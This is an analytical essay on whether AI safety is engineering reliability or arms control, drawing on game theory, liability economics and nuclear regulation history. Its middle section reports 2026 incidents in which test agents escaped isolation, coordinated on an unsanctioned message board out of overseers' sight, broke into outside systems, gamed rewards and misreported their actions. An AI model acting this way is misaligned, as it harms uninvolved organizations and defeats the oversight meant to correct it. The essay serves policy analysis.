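# AI safety as engineering reliability or as arms control

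## Two ways to describe restraint in building AI

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making these systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. In a 2015 *Quanta Magazine* interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, the UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a household robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven. The robot pursues a goal its owners gave it but misses another that they never thought to mention.

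The owners of such a robot can switch it off and send it back. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organization in New York, that nobody had yet offered even a plausible account of how people could forever keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete with one another, and the United States and China compete over the same technology. Any of these parties could practice unilateral restraint by slowing down, pausing or forgoing a system without a matching promise from its rivals. Whether that would be prudent or foolish depends a good deal on how one understands safety.

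### Reliability and arms control

Under the reliability framing, builders treat safety as a requirement for its own sake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of AI risks, describes safety engineering as assuring that a life-critical system, such as aircraft flight control or nuclear reactor control, acts as intended, with minimal harm, even when some of its components fail. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, finds closely similar concerns in AI, where systems should cope with noisy data, generalize to new cases and withstand deliberate attack. On this view, a developer that holds back a model it cannot control resembles an engineer who keeps a bridge closed until it passes its load test, regardless of what competing firms are doing.

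Under the arms-control framing, safety measures sacrifice an advantage, which is worthwhile only if rivals do the same. A competitor can catch up during months of testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on human-level AI could mean being behind permanently, so the temptation to break any agreement would be too strong for it to last. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his argument at length.

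*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gives a milder version. They count a willingness to delay or abandon a system as part of developing AI responsibly. They accept that companies have ordinary incentives to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators step in. But they think these incentives are weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. If being first to market is worth a lot, competition weakens these incentives further, and firms may end up less cautious than they would all prefer. Askell and her co-authors concede that the advantage of being first may turn out to be small, which would ease the pressure.

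An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts the two ways of thinking. It contends that nobody in a normal market builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that in a race between Washington and Beijing, both sides may know the technology is unsafe and still fear the other's success more. The two framings can therefore share the same estimate of the danger but differ over how much a rival's presence should change the decision.

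### Three questions to ask of a safety measure

Individual measures are easier to classify than whole policies, and you can do it mainly by asking three questions. Would you want the measure if you had no rival? Does it keep its value if the rival does not copy it? Do you want the rival to have it too?

A missile cap is an agreed limit on the number of missiles each side may hold. A state with no rival has little use for missiles, let alone for a cap on them. A state that caps its own arsenal while its rival keeps building saves some money but loses the balance the cap is meant to preserve. A state therefore accepts a cap in exchange for its rival accepting one too.

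A reactor's containment is the heavy structure around the core that keeps radioactive material in if the core melts. An operator would want one even if theirs were the only reactor on Earth. It works just as well if a neighbouring country builds reactors without containment, though the operator has good reason to hope the neighbour includes it, because fallout crosses borders. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) uses Chernobyl to show why containment deserves thought.

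*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes how an engineer builds a safety margin into a bridge. The engineer looks up the strength of the steel, divides it by a safety factor of, say, 3, and requires that the computed force on every part of every beam stay below the result in all simulations. The margin covers steel that is weaker than average and loads missing from the model. An engineer with no competitors would still want it. A competitor who uses less steel might bid lower and win the next contract, but that would not make the first bridge any weaker. The competitor's margin matters to the engineer mainly because the engineer may one day drive over the competitor's bridge.

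An AI safety test is harder to classify. Suppose a developer checks before release whether a model ignores its operators or resists being switched off. The developer would want to know this even if it had no rivals. Russell told Quanta Magazine that there is "a huge economic incentive to get it right", because one or two cases of a robot cooking a cat would be enough to stop people buying it. If a rival skips the test, the result still holds for the tested model, but the developer has spent time that the rival has not, and the rival's untested model may do damage that the developer's test cannot prevent. The developer should also want the rival to run the test, much as the reactor operator does. Whether that counts as arms control depends on how broadly one uses the term.

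A party wants its rival to adopt the missile cap and the containment alike, so this wish does not distinguish arms control from reliability. It does distinguish both from a weapon or a trade secret, which a party wants to keep to itself. The missile cap and the containment differ in how much each is worth when the rival does not adopt it.

An AI developer loses little by testing a model for faults, just as a builder loses little by measuring steel, but it may give up a lead if it withholds the model for six months because of a fault. Some tests protect people other than the developer or its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where safeguards against abuse for surveillance may cost a company more than they return unless the law makes the company liable. A monopolist might skip such safeguards too, so neither the reliability framing nor the arms control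 framing explains their absence very well, and the remedy is ordinary regulation.

### Three games

Game theory makes these differences precise. Two parties, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. A's payoff is R if both show restraint, T if only A races, P if both race, and S if only B races. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game A and B are in. Each table below lists A's payoff first.

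In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates it with the decision to build nuclear weapons, where building costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
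| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Both therefore build and get −1, although both would have gotten 0 by refraining. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement has to alter the payoffs, for example by penalizing cheating.

A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, has R > T, P > S and R > P. Each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and racing if the other races. The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a game of this type. Their reason is that racing threatens the racer itself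 with war, with loss of control and with a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their illustrative numbers are these:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman print the off-diagonal pairs the other way round. Read with A's payoff first, their version would make restraint the better reply even to a racing rival, which contradicts their own definition; the order above fits it.)

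In this game, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, because neither side gains by switching alone. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so refraining is better when *p* exceeds one ninth. That threshold is specific to this example, but in general, the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will refrain. Inspection helps more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that can see its rival keeping the agreement has no motive to cheat.

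In a harmony game, R > T and S > P, so restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Suppose that a bridge with a proper load margin is worth 3 to its builder and a bridge without one is worth 1, after the likely cost of collapse:

| | B keeps the margin | B cuts the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the margin** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **A cuts the margin** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

A's payoff does not depend on B at all, which is more than Harmony requires. Harmony requires only that keeping the margin always gives the higher payoff.

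The reliability framing matches the harmony game, and the arms-control framing in its usual form matches the prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a party has a selfish reason to want everyone to hold back, as a bridge builder does, but also a selfish reason not to hold back alone, as a missile power does. Showing that a race is not a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to show that anyone should stop alone.

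The kind of technology also doesn't determine which game applies. Building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma in the example above, but the same essay treats the decision to *use* them as a stag hunt, since a first strike brings retaliation but also destroys some of the enemy's missiles. The essay adds that if retaliatory forces were perfectly safe from attack, holding fire would be best for each side whatever the other did, and the game would be harmony.

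Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The 2026 essay concludes the opposite unless the probability of losing control is low, and race models with explicit numbers show how much the answer depends on that probability.

### Where the comparison comes from

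People usually credit the bridge comparison to Russell. Civil engineers, he said, have no separate field for bridges that do not fall down, because not falling down is part of building a bridge. He wanted AI researchers to think of control in the same way. In *Defining Intelligence* he wrote that, if nobody solves the control problem, the alternative is to put the brakes on AI or to prevent certain systems altogether, and that this would be extremely difficult because more intelligent systems have so much economic value.

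In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the field would "get there" if it adopted the safety practices of other branches of engineering, and that people worried about extinction were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting them. A year later he asked for hundreds of pages of specification, with acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked at an engineering firm, replies that a bridge designer can specify how far the bridge may sway under a given traffic load and wind, but nobody can write the equivalent for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes still regards the practices as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and criticizes OpenAI and its competitors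 for not following them.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the name "Engineering Conception" to the existing practice of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. It objects that this definition leaves out projects that a definition based on harm prevention would include.

A developer can believe that AI needs the methods of aviation and also believe that adopting them alone means losing to a rival. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has made the strategic claim for years, arguing that the arms-race description is mistaken. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she writes that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". In 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the contest to build human-level AI a "suicide race" rather than a traditional arms race. He thought that anyone who accepted that description could not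 sensibly cite China as a reason to hurry.

The Lowy Institute's article uses nearly the same word as Tegmark but makes the opposite prediction. Its "suicide region" is the period in which both governments understand the danger and race anyway. Tegmark's conclusion holds only if the danger falls on the builder and is large enough that coming second is better than winning.

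## Does an unsafe AI system harm its own builder?

Tegmark and Grace both hold that a developer has selfish reasons to slow down. Spelled out, the argument for doing so without a promise from anyone else needs four premises:

1. An unsafe system harms the party that builds it.
2. The builder can see the danger while there is still time to act.
3. Safety is mostly part of making the system work, so a builder saves little by skipping it.
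4. The harm a builder avoids by holding back outweighs what a rival gains in the meantime.

If all four premises are true, restraint is the builder's best choice whatever the rival does, as in a harmony game. Only premise 4 involves the rival, and Aschenbrenner in effect rejects it when he argues that a lag of months could be permanent. Someone could accept the other three premises and race anyway. If premise 1 is false, the builder has no selfish reason for care, and caution has to come from conscience or the law.

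The bridge comparison makes premise 1 look more obvious than it is. A collapsing bridge kills the people crossing it, but usually not the engineer who designed it. The engineer suffers because clients, courts and licensing boards hold engineers responsible.

### How harm reaches the builder

An unsafe AI system can hurt its builder just by being a bad product, like Russell's household robot. Lost sales give the builder a reason to fix the fault, but only if customers notice the fault and care about it.

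A system can also hurt people who neither built it nor bought it. The builder then suffers only if people discover the damage, trace it to the builder, and respond by suing, passing a law or losing trust in the company, and any of these steps may not happen.

Lastly, a loss of control could become a catastrophe that harms the builder along with everyone else, even if nobody traced the harm or sued over it. Tegmark has this case in mind when he speaks of a suicide race. Premise 1 is strongest here, but there is no record of such an event.

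In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their systems broke into other people's computers. Outsiders bore the damage in most of them.

### Who bore the damage in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, so it ran them with reduced safeguards inside isolated environments. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Over several days from July 10, they worked their way into Hugging Face in search of answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data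 and obtained credentials for its messaging platform.

Outside investigators confirmed the main points of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, and spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

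OpenAI was harmed too, though only in its research systems. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and by July 19 agents had administrator control of a research cluster. Customer data and the company's products were not affected. The break-in did not help the agents with their test. Most of them already had the right answer, and they kept attacking because they guessed wrong about how OpenAI scored the test.

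The order of events suggests that OpenAI reacted faster to its own losses than to another company's. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not learn what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed. When the internal service failed on July 4, the company opened a security incident the next day. It repaired the service and let the tests resume, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of that only after an alert on July 19 about unusual activity in its own systems. OpenAI says the staff who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. That may be the full explanation, but a company would also tend to discover problems in this order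 if it watched its own servers more closely than other people's.

OpenAI had also concentrated its safeguards on the models it sells, where a failure would have cost it sales. Much of the protection that these tests lacked already existed in those models. In later trials, ChatGPT's production setup cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

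The Medicare case is smaller. According to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent researching Australian government spending on health care logged into a government statistics portal on June 18 and then got into three more government systems (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, drawing on a Live Science report). The portal holds aggregate figures on Medicare and drug programs, while separate systems store individual claims, so the direct damage looks slight. All of it fell on the Australian government, which OpenAI did not inform for almost three months. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized for how the company had handled the incident, according to the Russian technology site The Geek (*OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*).

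Anthropic's case is the clearest example of an AI system harming others and not its builder. On July 30, the company disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during security tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner left the connection open. One model extracted credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, including one at a security firm with no connection to the test. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

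The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so they put neither at risk. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without that review the company might never have faced any consequences.

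The list has grown since October. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more. OpenAI still regards Hugging Face as the worst case. By the middle of the month its public list had reached 19 incidents. In one, a model paid for something it needed with a stranger's cryptocurrency, and in another, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, reports that the four newest entries all dated from June, but OpenAI found three of them only in August or September.

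OpenAI agents may have helped bring Wikipedia down in May by sending millions of automated queries, according to Selena Deckelmann, technology chief of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. She said the agents had also made unauthorized test edits, which readers never saw. The Hungarian outlet Infostart reported her comments in *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). Meta and Google have acknowledged incidents of their own. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* traces those, like Anthropic's, to test environments left connected to the internet.

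Some customers have been affected. *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that agents took 53 images users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside hosting sites. OpenAI had removed identifying details from the images before using them in training, so it could not determine which users to notify. Users who do not know their images were posted cannot complain or cancel their subscriptions over it.

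### What came back to the companies

Some of the damage did fall on the builders. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions of liability. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

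Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That leaves out staff time, new security and delayed research, so the full bill must be larger, and OpenAI itself speaks of "great cost". But investors do not seem to have lost faith. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and $15 million is about a thousandth of one percent of that. (OpenAI had also put off its stock market listing until the following year. Bloomberg gives no reason.)

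Regulation was even slower. Lawmakers pressed the companies to slow down, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Courts and legislatures take years, so it is too early to conclude that the companies will avoid large legal and regulatory costs. But a manager deciding in October how much to spend on safety has to guess at those later costs, and has good reason to discount them.

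### Bearing a tenth of the damage

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, but it had to clean up after them.

Suppose that a developer is about to release a system whose expected damage is $100 million, meaning the size of each possible accident multiplied by its probability and added up. Each week of further testing costs the developer $4 million and halves the expected damage. Suppose also that the developer ends up paying for a tenth of whatever damage occurs. In millions of dollars:

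| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Expected damage | Total cost to everyone | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 54 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.5 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3 | 22.3 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

Four weeks of testing is best for the developer and everyone else combined, but the developer does best by testing for one week. That leaves $50 million of expected damage, compared with about $6 million after four weeks. A better estimate of the risk would not change the developer's choice, because it already knows every number in the table. A monopolist would make the same choice, since the table does not include a rival.

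How long a developer tests depends on its share of the damage. The second week of testing removes $25 million of damage and costs $4 million, so it pays for itself once the developer bears more than 16% of the damage. The fourth week costs the same but removes only $6.25 million, so the share has to exceed 64%. A developer that bears less than 8% does not test at all. Lawmakers can raise the share by making developers liable, although for nuclear reactors many have instead capped what an operator must pay after an accident.

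Strict liability alone would not make developers pay for all the damage they cause. If courts made developers pay in full for every accident traced to them, but victims traced only one accident in ten, developers would still expect to pay for only a tenth of the damage. The Anthropic incidents show how accidents could go untraced, since the victims did not know they were victims. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so a firm worth $1.25 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could cover at most an eighth of it.

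It is hard to say what share of the harm builders bore in 2026. OpenAI's account gives no figure for Hugging Face's losses, and nobody has estimated the cost of an outage at Wikipedia or of a government losing control of its own portal. In the Anthropic incidents, the builder's share of the direct damage was about zero.

In a catastrophe that includes the builder, the people running the company would lose everything they have, so they have a reason to be careful even if no court would hold them liable. But this doesn't make their choice the right one for everybody else. Suppose the builder gains 10 from success and loses 100 from ruin. It comes out ahead on average as long as the probability of ruin is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the whole world gains 1,000 from success and loses 1,000,000 from ruin, the gamble is worth taking only if that probability is below about 0.1%. Between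 those two figures, a perfectly informed and perfectly selfish builder goes ahead with something the rest of the world would refuse. The gap arises because the builder's potential gain is larger relative to its potential loss than the world's is. The numbers are made up, and a builder with less to gain would be more careful.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason to take this kind of harm seriously, because the agents got into their own builder's systems as well as a stranger's. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it shows loss of control is possible with present models. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. But OpenAI regained control, so we can't infer from the incident how likely an irreversible loss of control is.

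### The pauses, and what ended them

Premise 1 is not simply false, because companies would then have carried on as before. Instead, OpenAI interrupted its work twice in three months and then withheld a finished model, and Anthropic shut down part of its training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI had announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow development until safeguards were ready.

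OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, when new security requirements were in place, and some smaller experimental runs on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Work on customer-facing products continued throughout. OpenAI released Astra in September.

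The second pause came on September 25, after an agent in a supposedly sealed training environment reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to September 2, while The Geek dates it to September 20. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

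OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week after the announcement, and has since decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company set its own agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every service that connected the training environment to the outside. So OpenAI's loss outlasts the short pause, and the models now practice on a stored copy of the web.

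At the end of September, after internal tests, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October (first reported by *The Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its task and its permissions, or at telling users what it had done. These are product faults, much like those of Russell's robot, and customers would have been the first to encounter them. OpenAI also gave up little by canceling, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September and could go on selling them. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

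Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its review and first saw signs of trouble. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring. Anthropic's own incidents prompted the pauses, and it had found them only because a rival had published one.

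Two earlier decisions at Anthropic are better evidence for the reliability framing, because the company made them before anyone outside had complained. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. Both decisions look like ordinary quality control, but they did not prevent the break-ins, the earliest of which happened that same April. Anthropic has since conceded that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is a problem for premise 2.

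None of these pauses depended on a rival pausing too. OpenAI and Anthropic both set conditions for their own safeguards and restarted when they judged that they had met them, which is what the reliability framing predicts. But the two companies happened to be holding back at the same time in the summer, and in September the heads of both were calling for a general slowdown, so neither had to let its closest competitor race ahead for long. The pauses were also brief, which limited the lost progress. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the first pause as a good sign, arguing that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) doubted that either company would reliably do so once market pressure grew.

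Anthropic does not claim that self-interest is enough. It says a company can pace its own work by putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but pacing the whole field requires verifiable coordination between industry and government. It wants a mechanism for this as soon as possible.

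## How containment and bridge standards came to be required

People who built bridges and reactors feared accidents, and fear sometimes stopped them from going ahead. But they also left out safety margins that would have slowed them down or lost them sales, most readily when the damage would fall on somebody else. The comparison with AI assumes instead that builders want a wide margin whatever their competitors do.

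### What a containment protects

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fuel keeps producing some heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep water moving through the core. If a large pipe breaks and the backup cooling fails too, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The containment is then the last barrier. Most containments can withstand an internal pressure of three to four atmospheres, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

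In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The containment kept nearly all the radiation inside, according to the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The owner still lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. In most of the AI break-ins of 2026, by contrast, outsiders bore the damage.

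The containment protected the people of Pennsylvania but not the reactor. Pumps and valves protect the owner's investment as well as the neighbors, so an owner that cared only about its own plant would buy good pumps but might skip the containment. Such an owner would have a reason to build one only if a release would bring lawsuits, a shutdown or a public backlash. Containment is therefore a weaker example of a safety measure that builders adopt in their own interest than it first appears.

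### Distance first, then walls

The first American reactors belonged to the government. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) recounts that the committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their equipment would prevent it. If the committee could think of a worse plausible accident, it judged the analysis inadequate. Some of Teller's friends called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Teller thought trial and error was intolerable for reactors because one mistake could endanger a whole city. The committee's first engineer, who believed safeguards should rest on experience, resigned after one meeting.

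The committee relied mainly on distance. Its 1950 rule of thumb set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a one-mile radius. A large modern plant, which produces about 3 million kilowatts, would need about 17 miles, and few utilities could have bought that much land near the cities they served.

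In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes much of the urgency to international rivalry. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win, meaning a race for prestige and allies rather than for weapons. The AEC now had to both promote and regulate the new industry. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

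Containment let utilities build closer to their customers. Libby told Senator Bourke Hickenlooper that the AEC would accept a reactor near a densely populated area if the containment could prevent any significant release. Consolidated Edison therefore gave its Indian Point plant, 24 miles from New York City, a double containment.

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) advisers did not always demand much before accepting a reactor site. In 1958 a rural cooperative planned a small reactor near Elk River, Minnesota. The cooperative's own worst-case estimate assumed that the core melted and the containment leaked at the specified rate. A person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours would then receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid (a rem measures the biological effect of radiation). Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards staff, said later that year that anything above 200 rem would concern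 him. The advisers found the site acceptable, on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and the cooperative acquired more land around the reactor.

In 1959 Beck's staff proposed minimum distances for all reactors, including 10 to 20 miles between the larger ones and big cities. Most of the industry's comments were hostile. Utility executives argued that the right distance depended on a reactor's design, and one warned that the public would remember any published figure. They wanted guidance and more research, but opposed any fixed distance that better engineering could not reduce. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

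The AEC's eagerness also weakened its own safety review. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee had too little information to be confident that the reactor would not endanger the public. The commissioners still granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, and one of the majority said that waiting might delay a very important program.

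### Who would pay for an accident

Utilities were more cautious than the government. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a serious accident could cost much more. Consolidated Edison's chairman said his company would not load fuel at Indian Point until somebody solved the insurance problem. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois without a law to address the problem.

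The reliability framing fits this episode well. Two companies that expected to pay for their own accidents were ready to stop, and neither based its decision on what a competitor would do. But they asked for relief from liability, and Congress granted it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public money to the private insurance and limited total liability for one accident to the sum of the two. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid promising the industry unlimited public money.

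An AEC study of the same year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, assuming that half of the radioactive fission products in the core escaped. Under the cap, victims of such an accident could have recovered about 8% of that sum unless Congress voted more, and the private insurance would have covered less than 1%. The act did guarantee victims a source of compensation, and Anderson attached safety amendments that made the advisory committee permanent, required its reports on license applications to be published, and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these amendments but accepted them to get the insurance.

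### Bigger reactors and a rejected ban

General Electric and Westinghouse competed for the reactor market in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money and win later orders. Westinghouse copied the offer, and together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but orders boomed. The manufacturers moved from 500-megawatt to 1,000-megawatt designs, although nobody had operated a plant much larger than 200 megawatts. They did not enlarge the containments in proportion, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core might break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed.

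Tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 then cast doubt on the emergency cooling. Steam kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break. The test core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the results were far from conclusive. Even so, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress while a task force looked for an answer.

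General Electric had also adopted a method called pressure suppression. If a pipe breaks, the steam bubbles through a pool of water, which condenses it and lowers the pressure. Westinghouse had a version that passed the steam over ice. Either method allows a smaller containment rated for a lower pressure.

Stephen Hanauer, a senior member of the AEC's staff, worried about what would happen if the steam bypassed the water. Hanauer (1971) sent colleagues a draft review of this problem, with a note saying that the meeting behind it had been poorly attended and had not fully discussed one of the decisions. Ten months later, in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) recommended that the AEC refuse all new designs of this kind after a cutoff date, perhaps two years away.

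Hanauer's reasons were mostly practical. The AEC had just concluded that General Electric had misinterpreted its own ten-year-old tests, and that the AEC had been wrong to accept that interpretation. Nobody tested the dividing wall between the two parts of the containment for strength or leaks. At the Quad Cities 2 plant, five valves that had to close for the system to work had stuck partly open, and the indicators had failed to show it. A smaller building concentrates any hydrogen that an accident produces, which makes an explosion more likely. Hanauer also doubted that these containments were much cheaper once all the costs were counted.

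Joseph Hendrie, a deputy director at the AEC, answered Hanauer five days later. Hendrie (1972) found the idea attractive in some ways and conceded that ordinary "dry" containments were simpler. But he wrote that the whole field, including regulators, had accepted pressure suppression. A reversal would call licensed plants into question, might block others under review, and "could well be the end of nuclear power." The AEC considered Hanauer's advice and disregarded it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Reactors at heart of Japanese nuclear crisis raised concerns*.

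Hanauer had proposed to stop only future designs. Hendrie saw that banning new ones would amount to a public admission about the old ones, and he objected to the consequences of that admission. In a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, he wrote that his notes from these years were often cryptic and sometimes wry or bad-tempered, and that outsiders could easily misread them. That may well explain the tone, but his argument is clear.

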